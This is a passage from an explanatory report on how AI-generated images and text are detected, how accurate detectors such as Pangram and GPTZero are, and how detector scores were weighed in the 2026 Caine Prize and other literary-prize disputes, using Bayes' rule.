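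Kamali and colleagues report that sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36 after the lesson. Bias moved slightly towards answering "machine" (by −0.12), which could be chance. These results don't fit the paper's headline gains of 9 percentage points overall and 14.2 points on real photographs. The average scores from the paper's regression show why. One group of analysts started with set A and the other with set B.

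| Pictures | Analysts before the lesson | Analysts after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

On the same pictures, the lesson added 5 or 6 points. The published 9 points is the difference between the two groups' improvements. One group moved from the harder set to the easier one and improved by 10 points, while the other moved from the easier set to the harder one and improved by 1. Subtracting one improvement from the other cancels out the effect of the lesson and leaves mostly the difference in difficulty between the sets.

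When the gains are calculated correctly, accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points on generated pictures and 3 on real photographs. These gains imply changes in d′ and bias very close to the published ones, whereas the headline figures would imply a shift towards answering "real". The lesson made analysts better at identifying generated pictures, but there is little evidence that it made them less likely to mistake real photographs for generated ones.

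The analysts took the second test straight after the lesson, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. The lesson would also become less useful once generators stopped making the faults it described. It covered pictures from 2024 and taught analysts to look for malformed text, but the copied signatures on ChatGPT's cartoons suggest that this is already a less reliable sign.

Style may remain a useful clue for longer than visible errors such as extra fingers. Among people who judged Kim and Kim's portraits on a phone, those who said they relied on texture scored 4 points higher than otherwise similar people, and those who looked for a painting-like appearance scored 2.4 points higher. *Human vs. AI* (2024) likewise found that people often judged by a general impression, without pointing to a visible fault. But a generator's maker can change its style, and users can ask for pictures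 that look like amateur snapshots, so a training course would need new examples as generators changed.

Checking for faults also can't prove that a picture is real, though a missing foot can nearly prove that one is machine-made. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), up to 99% of viewers recognised the most obvious generated pictures, but no more than 92% judged any one real photograph to be real. As generators improve, people trained to look for faults will find fewer in machine-made pictures, but they will still find misplaced shadows and bad anatomy in human ones.

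## How detection software works and how often it errs

A text detector calculates a score from the wording of a whole passage. Some detectors measure how predictable that wording is to a language model. Others are classifiers, programs that learn to separate human from machine-made text by training on labelled examples of both. The best-known evidence against detectors dates from 2023, when several of them relied on predictability, so it may not apply to the classifiers that publishers use in 2026.

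### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model generates text by giving every possible next word (strictly, every word or piece of a word) a probability and then picking one, usually one of the likelier ones. A detector can run the same calculation on a finished text. It feeds the text to a model and records the probability that the model gave to each word that really came next. After "She poured herself a cup of", a model might give "tea" a probability of one in four and "gravel" one in a million. The detector combines these probabilities into the text's perplexity, a measure of how much the wording surprised the model:

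perplexity = exp{ −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N] }

Here N is the number of words, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their probabilities. If four successive words had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity would be 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely choices.

Some detectors flag text as machine-written if its perplexity, a measure of how improbable its words are according to a language model, is below a threshold. They do this because chatbots favour probable words more than people do. Some also measure burstiness, which is how much perplexity varies across the text. GPTZero relies on both, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

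Human writing can also be predictable. People writing in a second language may use a narrow vocabulary and familiar constructions, and technical fields encourage standard phrases (Schnell, *Who Wrote This?*, 2026). Famous texts are predictable because models have already seen them in training. For example, detectors of this type wrongly label the Declaration of Independence as machine-written (Emi and Spero, *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, 2024).

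### Training a classifier on pairs

According to The Week's *Pangram* (2026), Emi and Spero work for Pangram Labs, which makes a detector that publishers use to vet manuscripts. To build an early version, they started with about 28 million documents written by people in 2021 or earlier, before ChatGPT existed. For some of these, they had language models write a "synthetic mirror", a document on the same subject and of about the same length. *DAMAGE* (2025) gives the example of a customer review, where the prompt asks for a review of the same business with the same star rating and a similar number of words. The pairing stops the classifier from identifying machine text by subject or length alone, much as the matched photographs did in the intelligence analysts' test.

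A neural network then scores texts of both kinds, and training adjusts the network so that its scores move closer to the correct labels. Developers don't program it to check for specific signs, such as the word "delve" or lists of three.

Most pairs are so easy that the network soon stops learning from them. Emi and Spero therefore ran the partly trained classifier on the rest of their human documents, generated mirrors of the ones it wrongly flagged, and trained it again on these harder pairs. This step, called hard negative mining, trains the classifier further on human writing that resembles a machine's, so it mainly lowers the false-alarm rate.

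A classifier may still do worse on kinds of writing that were missing from its training. Emi and Spero tested this by training a classifier without any email. It wrongly flagged as machine-written 0.8% of the emails from Enron, an energy company whose internal messages became public after it collapsed. After they trained it on most of those emails, it made no errors on the 1,000 they had held back.

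### What a score of "100% AI" means

According to Schnell, the figure in "98% AI-generated" might be, among other things, an estimate of the share of AI-like sentences or a raw score that the software has rescaled to look like a percentage. It is not necessarily a 98% probability that a machine wrote the text, though it looks like one.

Pangram's score estimates how much AI contributed to the wording. To train version 3, Pangram had three chatbots edit human texts according to 303 instructions, such as "Make this more descriptive", and measured how much each edited version differed from its original. Untouched human texts counted as 0, fully generated ones as 1, and edited ones fell in between. The detector learned to estimate this number from the final text alone. According to Pangram (2026), version 3.3 labels a text as human if it scores up to 0.25 and as AI if it scores 0.75 or more,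 with bands for light and moderate AI assistance in between.

A score of 1 therefore means that the wording resembles text that a chatbot generated from scratch, not that the detector is certain. Pangram 3.1 reported confidence separately, giving a level for the label on each window, or stretch of text. The score also isn't the probability that an accusation would be correct, because that depends partly on the base rate, which a detector can't determine from the text.

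### An audit of four detectors

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a free detector that OpenAI had trained on text from GPT-2. Jabarian received funding from the University of Chicago, where both researchers work, and from a Google research programme. Both researchers declared no conflicts of interest.

One study used 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Average length ranged from 80 words for the Amazon reviews to 967 for the novel excerpts. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage.

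Comparing detectors at one threshold can mislead, because their scores are on different scales. Even one detector's scale can shift between genres. The threshold that best separated Pangram's scores was 0.002 for restaurant reviews but almost exactly 1 for novels. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a policy cap, which is the highest false-alarm rate an institution will accept. The institution adjusts each detector's threshold to stay under that rate on texts known to be human, then compares how many machine-made texts each detector misses. The ranges in the table cover the four AI models.

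| Detector | False alarms, threshold 0.5 | Misses, threshold 0.5 | Misses, false alarms capped at 1% | Misses, false alarms capped at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–0.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% | 100% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.4–14% | 0.8–23% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

GPTZero seems to have failed the stricter cap because about 14 human-written passages scored as high as the machine-made ones, so it could get below 0.5% only by flagging nothing. The company objects that the researchers used the wrong output, an average over sentences instead of the verdict on the whole document. When it reran the test with the document verdict, GPTZero caught 99.3% of the machine-made texts and wrongly flagged one human text, while Pangram caught 98.9% and also wrongly flagged one. The objection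 is plausible, but GPTZero was testing its own product, and it used a version released after the audit.

The audit is weakest on fiction, although novels make up half of the passages. The human excerpts all predate 2000 and come from Project Gutenberg, a library mostly of old books whose copyright has expired. Some contain no full stops. A detector could separate them from 2025 chatbot prose by their age or punctuation, so a perfect score on them doesn't show how it would perform on contemporary novels. Some machine-made passages were also easy to identify from their content, such as a short example in the appendix in which Claude politely refuses to make jokes about people with dwarfism.

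The sample is also too small to test very strict caps. One false alarm in 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, five times the strictest cap of 0.01%. Jabarian and Imas report Pangram's misses under that cap, even though Pangram raised one false alarm and so exceeded it.

Detectors also had more trouble with short texts. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews, and GPTZero missed up to 13% of machine-made Amazon reviews. Pangram requires at least 50 words because a few words of context don't show whether a person or a chatbot chose a word like "delve." People can also alter machine-made text to make it harder to detect. When software rewrote the passages, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram never missed more than 5%.

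### Newer detectors and newer models

Epoch AI tested detectors from June 2026 on contemporary writing, including fiction. The 495 human passages, each about 500 words long and written before 2022, came from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote some passages from a basic prompt and others in imitation of an author, using five samples of that author's work. Epoch AI doesn't state who paid for the test.

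Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the human passages. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 16 of the 165 fiction passages, or 10%, but only 3 of the other 330. All three caught at least 99% of the text from basic prompts. They missed more of the imitations, mainly in science, where each missed about a quarter or more. In fiction, Pangram missed 1 of 99 imitations, GPTZero 2 and Originality.ai 5.

Including five samples in a prompt did little to disguise machine-written fiction, whereas fine-tuning on an author's complete works had hidden nearly all of it from an earlier version of Pangram. There were no false alarms, which is encouraging, but the human-written fiction came from only 33 authors, all already published and well known.

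Pangram released Pangram 4 in July 2026. The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports the company's own figures, which are that the detector catches 99.66% of machine-made text and wrongly flags about one in 24,000 human documents. According to Kharisma's *Pangram 4 review* (2026), that false-alarm rate applies to long English texts written in complete sentences. By the company's figures, the detector misses 5.3% of machine-made text in Urdu and 3.2% in Persian, compared with 0.3% in English.

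Version 4.1, which matched Gemini 4 Carbon's hit rate in Desai and colleagues' test, flagged none of the 9,687 human documents. With a sample of that size, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1 in 3,200, so the result is compatible with the company's figure but can't confirm it. The test wasn't fully independent, since one author works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models were included. Before calculating the false-alarm rate, the researchers also removed non-English text and documents they weren't sure a human had written.

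Free detection programs, at least, make many more errors on ordinary web pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Binoculars and an open version of Pangram on 1.77 million English pages from before 2022. Both programs flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were unrelated. If the two programs had the same false-alarm rate, the expected figure implies that it was about 5.5%. Because they rarely made the same mistake, a page that both programs flag is much more suspicious than one that only one of them flags.

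Chatbots can be much worse than specialised detectors at identifying short machine-made text. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) cut German chat messages to their first 25 words and asked four commercial models who had written them. No model recognised more than 16% of the machine-made messages, although GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had written them. The messages did contain usable evidence, because simple programs that counted words and phrases could tell the human and machine messages apart well, and so could people in another experiment. These results don't conflict with those of Desai and colleagues, who used newer chatbots and documents averaging 751 words.

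### Text that a person wrote and a chatbot edited

Detectors have the most trouble with mixed text, partly because people disagree about how to label it. Desai and colleagues count human writing as AI prose if a chatbot has polished it at all, even where the chatbot changed only about 2% of the words. By that definition, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified 81% of rewritten or polished texts and all of the fully human ones. The researchers did not score Pangram on these texts because its makers count a text as AI-assisted only after a certain amount of editing.

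Whether a detector's result is an error depends on what counts as AI-written. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts of scientific papers from 2013 to 2015. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the originals. After an AI lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. A journal that forbids any AI use would count the 36% that Pangram didn't flag as misses, while a journal that only wants to know whether a machine wrote the paper would count the 64% it flagged as false alarms.

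Labels such as "mixed" need particular caution. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero and Pangram labelled very few university applicants' essays from before ChatGPT as "AI". Counting "mixed" labels as well raised both detectors' false-alarm rates, and GPTZero's rose about tenfold when the researchers also accepted less confident results. AI-edited text may be harder to characterise. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that some words were more common in it than in human text, such as "notably", which was 27 times as common, but found no consistent overall style.

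A detector may also assign parts of a mixed document to the wrong source. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes an article that openly quotes passages by ChatGPT. Pangram 4.1 rated the article 93% human and labelled segments containing some of ChatGPT's passages as human with high confidence. In another trial, identical sentences changed category when the text around them changed. This is one document, and most of it may well be human, but it shows why a detector's highlighting of a particular sentence is poor evidence of who wrote it.

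### Bias against groups of writers

In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL language test. Schnell reports that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the essays as machine-written, and that 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false-alarm rate fell to 11.6%, so AI assistance made the essays look more human to the detectors.

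Later detectors did far better on the same essays. In 2024, Emi and Spero tested Pangram on all 91, which they had kept out of its training, and it flagged none. It also flagged none of 3,907 essays by school pupils learning English and about 5 of 5,600 by students at Asian universities. They report that an updated GPTZero flagged 7.7% of the TOEFL essays, or 1.1% if "possible AI content" doesn't count as a flag. These are a company's tests of its own product and a rival's, but Schnell also cites a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and found no disadvantage for non-native writers. Detectors can therefore avoid the bias of 2023, which came largely from treating predictable wording as a sign of a machine.

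Other groups may still face a higher risk. Pangram reported slightly more false alarms in version 3.3 on human writing that had passed through Google Translate, which could affect authors who translate their own work that way. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that a free detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh and generally gave human text higher AI scores than machine text. Another detector, which the researchers trained on Kazakh, ranked the two kinds of text well but needed a different threshold for new human writing. A detector that separates human from machine text well can therefore still flag too many human writers if its threshold is wrong.

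*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) used OpenAI's 2019 detector, so its results can't show how current detectors classify autistic writers' work. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI reported results by writers' first language, dialect or disability, and neither included poems. Pangram's maker says poetry is challenging for the detector, and the shortest poems fall below the detector's 50-word minimum.

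### Is there a limit to detection?

In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues argued that if machine text comes to resemble human text closely enough, no detector can work well. They judged detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine-made text gets a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human one. This is equivalent to the score in a blind test where the task is to pick the machine-made text from a pair. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. In Jabarian and Imas's main test, Pangram's AUROC was at least 0.998 for every genre and model.

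Imagine that every possible text has one probability of coming from a human source and another of coming from a machine. The total variation distance, or TV, measures how far apart these two sets of probabilities are:

TV = ½ × Σ |P_human(x) − P_machine(x)|

The sum covers every possible text x. TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text. TV is also the largest possible gap between a detector's hit rate and its false-alarm rate. With a TV of 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of machine-made ones.

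The bound on AUROC follows from that gap. If we plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, AUROC is the area under the curve. The curve can never be more than TV above the diagonal that represents guessing, nor can the hit rate exceed 1. The area under the highest curve that obeys both limits is

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. Schnell gives a related limit on accuracy. In a balanced test, even an ideal detector that knew both sets of probabilities would be right at most (1 + TV)/2 of the time, or 60% here.

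Chakraborty and colleagues replied in 2023 that TV depends on how much text the detector receives. Small differences accumulate over a longer text or several texts from one source. Suppose a single passage gives a TV of 0.2 and the evidence in it follows two bell curves of equal width. Then 25 independent passages give a TV of about 0.8, and 100 give about 0.99. The bound on AUROC rises from 0.68 for one passage to 0.98 for 25 and more than 0.999 for 100.

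Both arguments are mathematically sound, but they depend on different assumptions. The bound applies to any detector that has only the text, and it is a serious limit only if TV is small. Sadasivan and colleagues expected TV to shrink as models improved. The reply requires TV to stay above zero, because otherwise more text doesn't help. It also requires that all the passages come from the same source and that each one adds new evidence. Passages from one story share a subject and a narrator, so they add less evidence than independent ones would, and passages in a mixed document don't all come from the same source. A critic can use hundreds of pages of a novel but can't collect more text from a short poem.

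Schnell adds that neither human nor machine writing has a single set of probabilities. Lawyers and novelists write differently, and one model's writing changes with the prompt, so each pair of sources has its own TV.

Test results give a rough minimum for the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text, because no detector's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than TV. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the machine-made texts in Desai and colleagues' collection with no false alarms, so TV there must be at least about 0.97, which puts the upper limit on AUROC above 0.999. The theoretical limit therefore hardly restricted detectors in 2026 on ordinary prompted text of several hundred words. Pangram caught 3% of the fine-tuned fiction, which implies only that TV was at least about 0.03. The true distance could be small, or it could be large enough for a better detector to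 catch much more.

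## The 2026 Caine Prize and what a detector score proves

Even a detector that makes very few errors can't settle on its own who wrote a particular story, because the likelihood that a machine wrote it also depends on how common machine-made stories are and on any other evidence about the author. In an autumn 2026 dispute over the Caine Prize for African Writing, an award for a single short story, the opposing evidence was a detector's score and an author's drafts.

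### The accusation and the review

On 6 October the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the prize for *The Blue Fighter*, first published in The Shallow Tales Review, according to Brittle Paper's *BP Interview Exclusive* (2026). The story is about a civil servant who quits his job and spends his family's money on exotic fish during Zimbabwe's hyperinflation. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that the prize was worth about $13,000.

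Days later The Atlantic published *Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI*, by the journalist Vauhini Vara. Vara had run the story, all the previous winning stories and other writing by Kundizeza through Pangram, according to Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn’t It?* (2026). Pangram flagged everything in *The Blue Fighter* except an excerpt from another author's poem.

Kundizeza denied using AI. In ABC News' *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026), he said that the story drew on his own family's life and that its differences from his earlier work were not suspicious, since a writer can change styles or improve a great deal in five years. His denial is weak evidence, because most people who had cheated would also deny it. According to Longreads' (2026) summary of Vara's reporting, authors suspected of using AI used to admit it but no longer do.

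Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, told Vara that she wanted proof "that does not come from a machine" and that she would begin by believing Kundizeza. The prize opened a review on 11 October, after the article came out. Its staff interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine, and an independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of his drafts (information stored about a file, such as when it was created or saved). According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, Kundizeza worked on the story from April to June 2025, corresponded at length with the poet who inspired it, and made four Word documents before the final version, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing.

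On 11 November the trustees announced that they had found no evidence of generative AI and that the award stood. Kundizeza was relieved but said the inquiry had not been necessary, as Mutsaka (2026) reported in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*. The Atlantic defended its article, telling NPR that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winners as 100% human and that raising the possibility that Pangram was right about the 26th was therefore in the public interest.

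### From a score to a probability

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far a detector's flag should change anyone's mind. With b for the base rate, H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged story is machine-made is

P(machine-made, given a flag) = b × H / [b × H + (1 − b) × F]

Nobody knows the true rates for prize entries, so these numbers are invented. Suppose 5% of stories are machine-made, and a detector flags 97% of those and 0.1% of human-written stories. Out of 100,000 stories, 5,000 are machine-made, and the detector flags 4,850 of them. It also flags 95 of the 95,000 human-written stories, so about 98% of the flagged stories are machine-made.

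If the false-alarm rate is 1%, the detector flags 950 human stories instead of 95, and the probability that a flagged story was machine-written falls to 84%. About one in six accused authors would be innocent.

Further evidence is easier to add if the probabilities are written as odds. A base rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 that a story is machine-made. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a flag is 970 times as likely for a machine-made story as for a human one (97% divided by 0.1%). Multiplying the odds by 970 gives about 51 to 1, or 98% as before.

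Now suppose that the author shows drafts, and that someone who wrote the story is fifty times more likely to have drafts like these than someone who generated it. Dividing the 51-to-1 odds that the story was machine-made by 50 leaves odds of about 1 to 1, so the story is now about as likely to be human as machine-made.

| False-alarm rate | Probability after the flag | Probability after the flag and the drafts |
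|---|---|---|
| 1 in 24,000 (Pangram's own figure) | 99.9% | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 51% |
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 9% |

So two people could agree about the drafts and still reach opposite conclusions about the author, because one trusts the detector more than the other. The percentages also depend on the share of stories that are machine-made. If that share were only 1%, the 51% in the middle row would be about 16%.

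Choosing between the rows would require knowing the false-alarm rate for recent short stories by African writers. Pangram's rate of one in 24,000 is an average over many kinds of document, and the rate for a particular kind could be much higher.

### What drafts can show

The factor of fifty is also a guess, and it should depend on what the drafts contain. Four files and 27 hours are not hard to fake. If the hours come from Word's editing time, they measure how long a document was open, whatever the author was doing, so someone could save a generated story four times and leave it open. Changes between the versions are much better evidence, such as a scene that moves, a character who disappears, or a sentence that the author tries three ways and then cuts. A chatbot could invent these too, but a cheat would have to think of it, and do it before the accusation for the dates to look right. The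 prize announced the number of drafts and how long they took but published no passages from them, so outsiders can't tell whether fifty is too high or too low.

Interviews add evidence that files can't, because an author who made the choices in a story can usually explain them. Correspondence with another person is even stronger evidence, because its dates don't depend on the author's own computer and the other person can confirm what it was about.

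The calculation also assumes that a story is either human or machine-made. A person might write a story over several weeks and then ask a chatbot to polish it. The drafts, hours and letters would be genuine, but a detector might still correctly flag the final text, as Pangram did with most of the lightly edited scientific abstracts. An examiner could check whether the wording changed throughout the story between one saved version and the next. Nobody has published evidence that this happened to *The Blue Fighter*, and Kundizeza denies using AI in his writing.

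Records of process can also support a claim that a work was made with AI. Dancey-Downs writes in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines* that the new Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, a French prize for fiction written with AI, requires entrants to submit their prompts and explain their method.

### The 25 earlier winners

The Atlantic's strongest point was that Pangram had flagged none of the previous winning stories. Most of them won before ChatGPT existed, so a flag on one of those would almost certainly have been a false alarm. Like Kundizeza's story, they were literary short fiction by African authors, which made them a sensible test of whether Pangram mistook that kind of prose for a machine's.

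Twenty-five stories are too few to detect anything but a high false-alarm rate, though. If Pangram wrongly flagged 20% of such stories, the chance of it passing all 25 would be under 0.5%, so a bias that strong is very unlikely. But that chance would be 28% if the false-alarm rate were 5%, and 78% if it were 1%. The archive therefore does little to help choose between the rows of the table.

It also can't show how Pangram scores what people write now. Alex Kirshner, a journalist quoted by The Week, worries that he has begun to absorb a chatbot's way of thinking, and he rewrites his own sentences until Pangram stops flagging them. If human prose has become more like chatbots' prose since 2022, Pangram will be more likely to wrongly flag a story from 2025 than one from 2005.

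The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of works scanned. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written stories, a scan of 26 such stories has a 23% chance of flagging at least one. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is under 3% for 26 stories but 39% for 500, and scanning 500 prize-winning stories wouldn't take long. Someone who scans enough archives will eventually find a human author who gets flagged, and readers will hear about that author and not about the hundreds who passed.

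This undermines the argument that a flag must be right because an error would be such a coincidence. It doesn't reduce the 98% or the 84%, which already allow for false alarms among all the human stories in the pile. How unlikely an error was depends on why the story was scanned. If Vara suspected the new winner and used the old ones as a control, the probability of a false alarm on that one story was 1% or less. If she would have written about any winner that Pangram flagged, the relevant probability is that of at least one false alarm among all 26.

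### A critic's impression after the scan

Vara relied on her own reading as well as Pangram. She wrote that the narrator had "all the personality of a chatbot", and allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026) quotes her calling the story "maudlin and full of tired tropes". If her reading was independent evidence, it could matter a great deal. A flag from one of Russell and colleagues' expert readers multiplied the odds that a text was machine-written by about 14, at least for journalism. The same multiplier would bring the even odds left after the drafts back up to a probability of 93%.

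But those experts judged texts without knowing what anyone else thought of them. A critic who has already seen a score of nearly 100% AI is like Porter and Machery's readers, who rated the same poems lower when they believed a machine had written them. The critic's impression then partly reflects the score, so counting both would count some of the evidence twice. Literary Hub describes the scan as the source of Vara's discovery, although she may have had doubts before she ran it. Any notes she made on a first reading, before the scan, would be much stronger evidence than the same words written afterwards.

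Later praise for the story has the same weakness. Nhlandla Duba, a Zimbabwean linguist at the University of Pretoria, said it sounded human, but by then the dispute was public. The prize's judges read the story before anyone scanned it, but they were choosing the best story and may never have considered whether a machine wrote it.

"Maudlin" is a judgment of quality, and a jury had just chosen this story over the rest of the shortlist. A specific observation would be better evidence that a machine wrote it, such as a sentence pattern that is common in chatbots' fiction and rare in fiction by people.

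The comparison with Kundizeza's other writing could be more useful than either. If a detector rates an author's older work as human-written but flags the new story, it probably isn't just mistaking that author's usual style for machine writing. Still, Kundizeza's reply that writers change is reasonable, and the comparison can't show whether a writer's style changed or the writer used AI.

### Commonwealth, Goncourt and other disputes

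In May 2026 the British magazine Granta published the regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers soon accused the Caribbean winner, the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, of generating *The Serpent in the Grove* with AI. Some were suspicious of sentences such as "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men". Vara also tested Pangram informally on the prize's archive. Kejera (2026) reports in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that, of all the winning stories since 2012, Pangram flagged at least some AI use only in Nazir's and in stories by two other writers.

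Literary Hub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* points out that the prize's entry rules had no clause about AI. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, said it didn't use AI checkers because the entries are unpublished, and giving them to a checker would raise questions of consent and ownership. It relied on the shortlisted writers' statements that they had used no AI. After an investigation, it said it was satisfied and named Nazir the overall winner. But Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said that the judges might have rewarded an instance of AI plagiarism and that "perhaps we never will know". UnHerd (2026) reports that Granta ended all its outside publishing partnerships on 19 June.

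The French case ended differently. In September a pseudonymous account on X posted results from Pangram, which had rated *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien, as 100% AI-generated. Orélien replied that he had drafted the book in 2019, according to Entangled Text's *Prize-winning French novelist dropped from Goncourt list* (2026). The organisers of the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary prize, investigated and removed the novel from their longlist. In October his Canadian publisher, Boréal, cut ties with him. Orélien says he used AI for research but not to write the book, and has admitted to plagiarism in earlier work.

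That admission bears on his honesty, but it isn't evidence that a machine wrote this novel. A draft from 2019 would be excellent evidence that a machine didn't, and far stronger than any draft from 2025, because no chatbot in 2019 could have written a publishable novel. An examiner would have to confirm the date, and the draft would have to closely resemble the finished book.

The publisher Hachette also withdrew a novel, *Shy Girl*, in a dispute over suspected AI use. The Goncourt's eventual winner, Philippe Jaenada, was treated differently. According to a headline that accompanies Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner* (2026), he admitted the day after he won that he had used AI, and the news raised complaints of a double standard. Whether the prize was inconsistent depends on what each novelist did with AI.

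Pangram had flagged Kundizeza, Nazir and Orélien, yet two kept their prizes and one lost his place on a longlist. We can't judge Pangram's accuracy from these decisions, because the organisers looked at different evidence and set their own standards of proof. Each also had a reputation to protect, since clearing a winner vindicates the judges who chose them.

### Who gets accused, and who should check

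NPR notes that all the writers in this year's prize scandals were nonwhite. Wakatama calls the accusations racism, and the Radical Books Collective, which runs book clubs and literary events, called them "digital lynchings". Kundizeza said AI was biased against people like him who write about their own cultures.

These complaints combine two claims that need different evidence. One is that the software makes more mistakes about some writers than others. Kejera argues that detectors are unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English. But NPR acknowledges that the bias against non-native writers appeared in older detectors and that most studies of Pangram have not found it. The archive of Caine winners also counts against a severe bias, though a moderate one remains possible.

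The other claim is about who gets scanned, and having an accurate detector doesn't rebut it. Suppose two groups of authors use AI equally often and the detector is equally reliable for both. If journalists scan ten times as many stories from one group, that group will receive ten times as many accusations, both true and false. Readers will then associate AI with that group and scan it more. Journalists could answer this charge by choosing which prizes to scan before they know any results and publishing the complete list, including the winners that passed.

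Wakatama also said that the accusers were not "from amongst our own people", which was not true in the Commonwealth case. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) reports that Hosein, a writer judging a Caribbean literary festival's story contest, pressed the accusation against Nazir. Hosein pointed out that Nazir had admitted altering his headshot with AI and asked why he would stop there. This is a poor argument about the story, since many people who retouch a photograph would never have a machine write their fiction. But it shows that suspicion came from within the region as well as from American magazines.

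There is still a good case for public checks. A prize gives one writer money and attention that others competed for, and judges who admired a story have little reason to investigate it. The Caine Prize examined Kundizeza's drafts only because The Atlantic had published an accusation. Before that, the prize had no published process for raising a concern.

The harm to an innocent author is also large and hard to undo. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still hold on to the Pangram score, and that anyone who disputes it seems to be against technology. The Authors Guild, an American organisation of professional writers, warns against accusing anyone on the basis of a detector alone, which seems right. A flag that is correct 84% or even 98% of the time is a good reason to ask an author for drafts, but it doesn't justify naming the author in a headline before anyone has checked the drafts. Vara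 had spoken to Wakatama, who planned to approach Kundizeza, but the article appeared before the review began.

### The rules for 2027

The Caine Prize opened entries for 2027 on 23 November, with a deadline of 25 January. Publishers must make a declaration about AI for each story they submit, and every shortlisted writer must make one too. Judges will receive guidance on assessing and raising concerns, and the prize will publish its process for reviewing them.

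The new policy bars AI-generated text, even if a person has edited or rewritten it, and stories translated by AI, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026), published by a company that sells AI writing tools. Writers may still use software to check grammar and spelling. This is stricter than a ban on machine-made stories, since a writer who rewrote every sentence of a chatbot's draft would also be ineligible. The policy will be hard to enforce from the finished text because thorough rewriting can remove the features that detectors measure. The declarations help because a writer who signs a false one has broken a clear rule, which Nazir's accusers could not claim without an AI clause.

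The prize must also get the writer's consent before anyone runs a story through a detector on its behalf. This answers Kejera's objection to scans that authors never agreed to, although a writer who refuses during a dispute may look guilty. The rule wouldn't have prevented the 2026 dispute, because the prize didn't run the scan that led to it. The Caine Prize considers stories that are already published, and any reader can paste one into Pangram.

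## What happens when readers are told a machine wrote it

If readers see the declarations that the Caine Prize now requires, the declarations will act as labels. A label is a statement about a work's origin, and it may be true or false. Researchers measure how labels affect readers by changing the stated author and keeping the text the same.

### The same words under different authors

Researchers give readers the same text and tell each reader, at random, that either a person or an AI model wrote it. If the average ratings under the two labels differ by more than chance would produce, the label must be the cause. Because the text is the same, at least one of the labels has to be false. The choice of human author also matters, because readers may favour a famous writer for reasons unrelated to AI.

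The poems in Porter and Machery's study and the stories in Sears and Weisberg's both did better when readers were told a human wrote them. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, is the largest investigation, with 16 experiments on 27,491 people between March 2023 and June 2024. ChatGPT generated most of the poems and stories in these experiments. In most of the experiments, the human label was only "a participant in a prior study", so readers weren't comparing a machine with a celebrated author.

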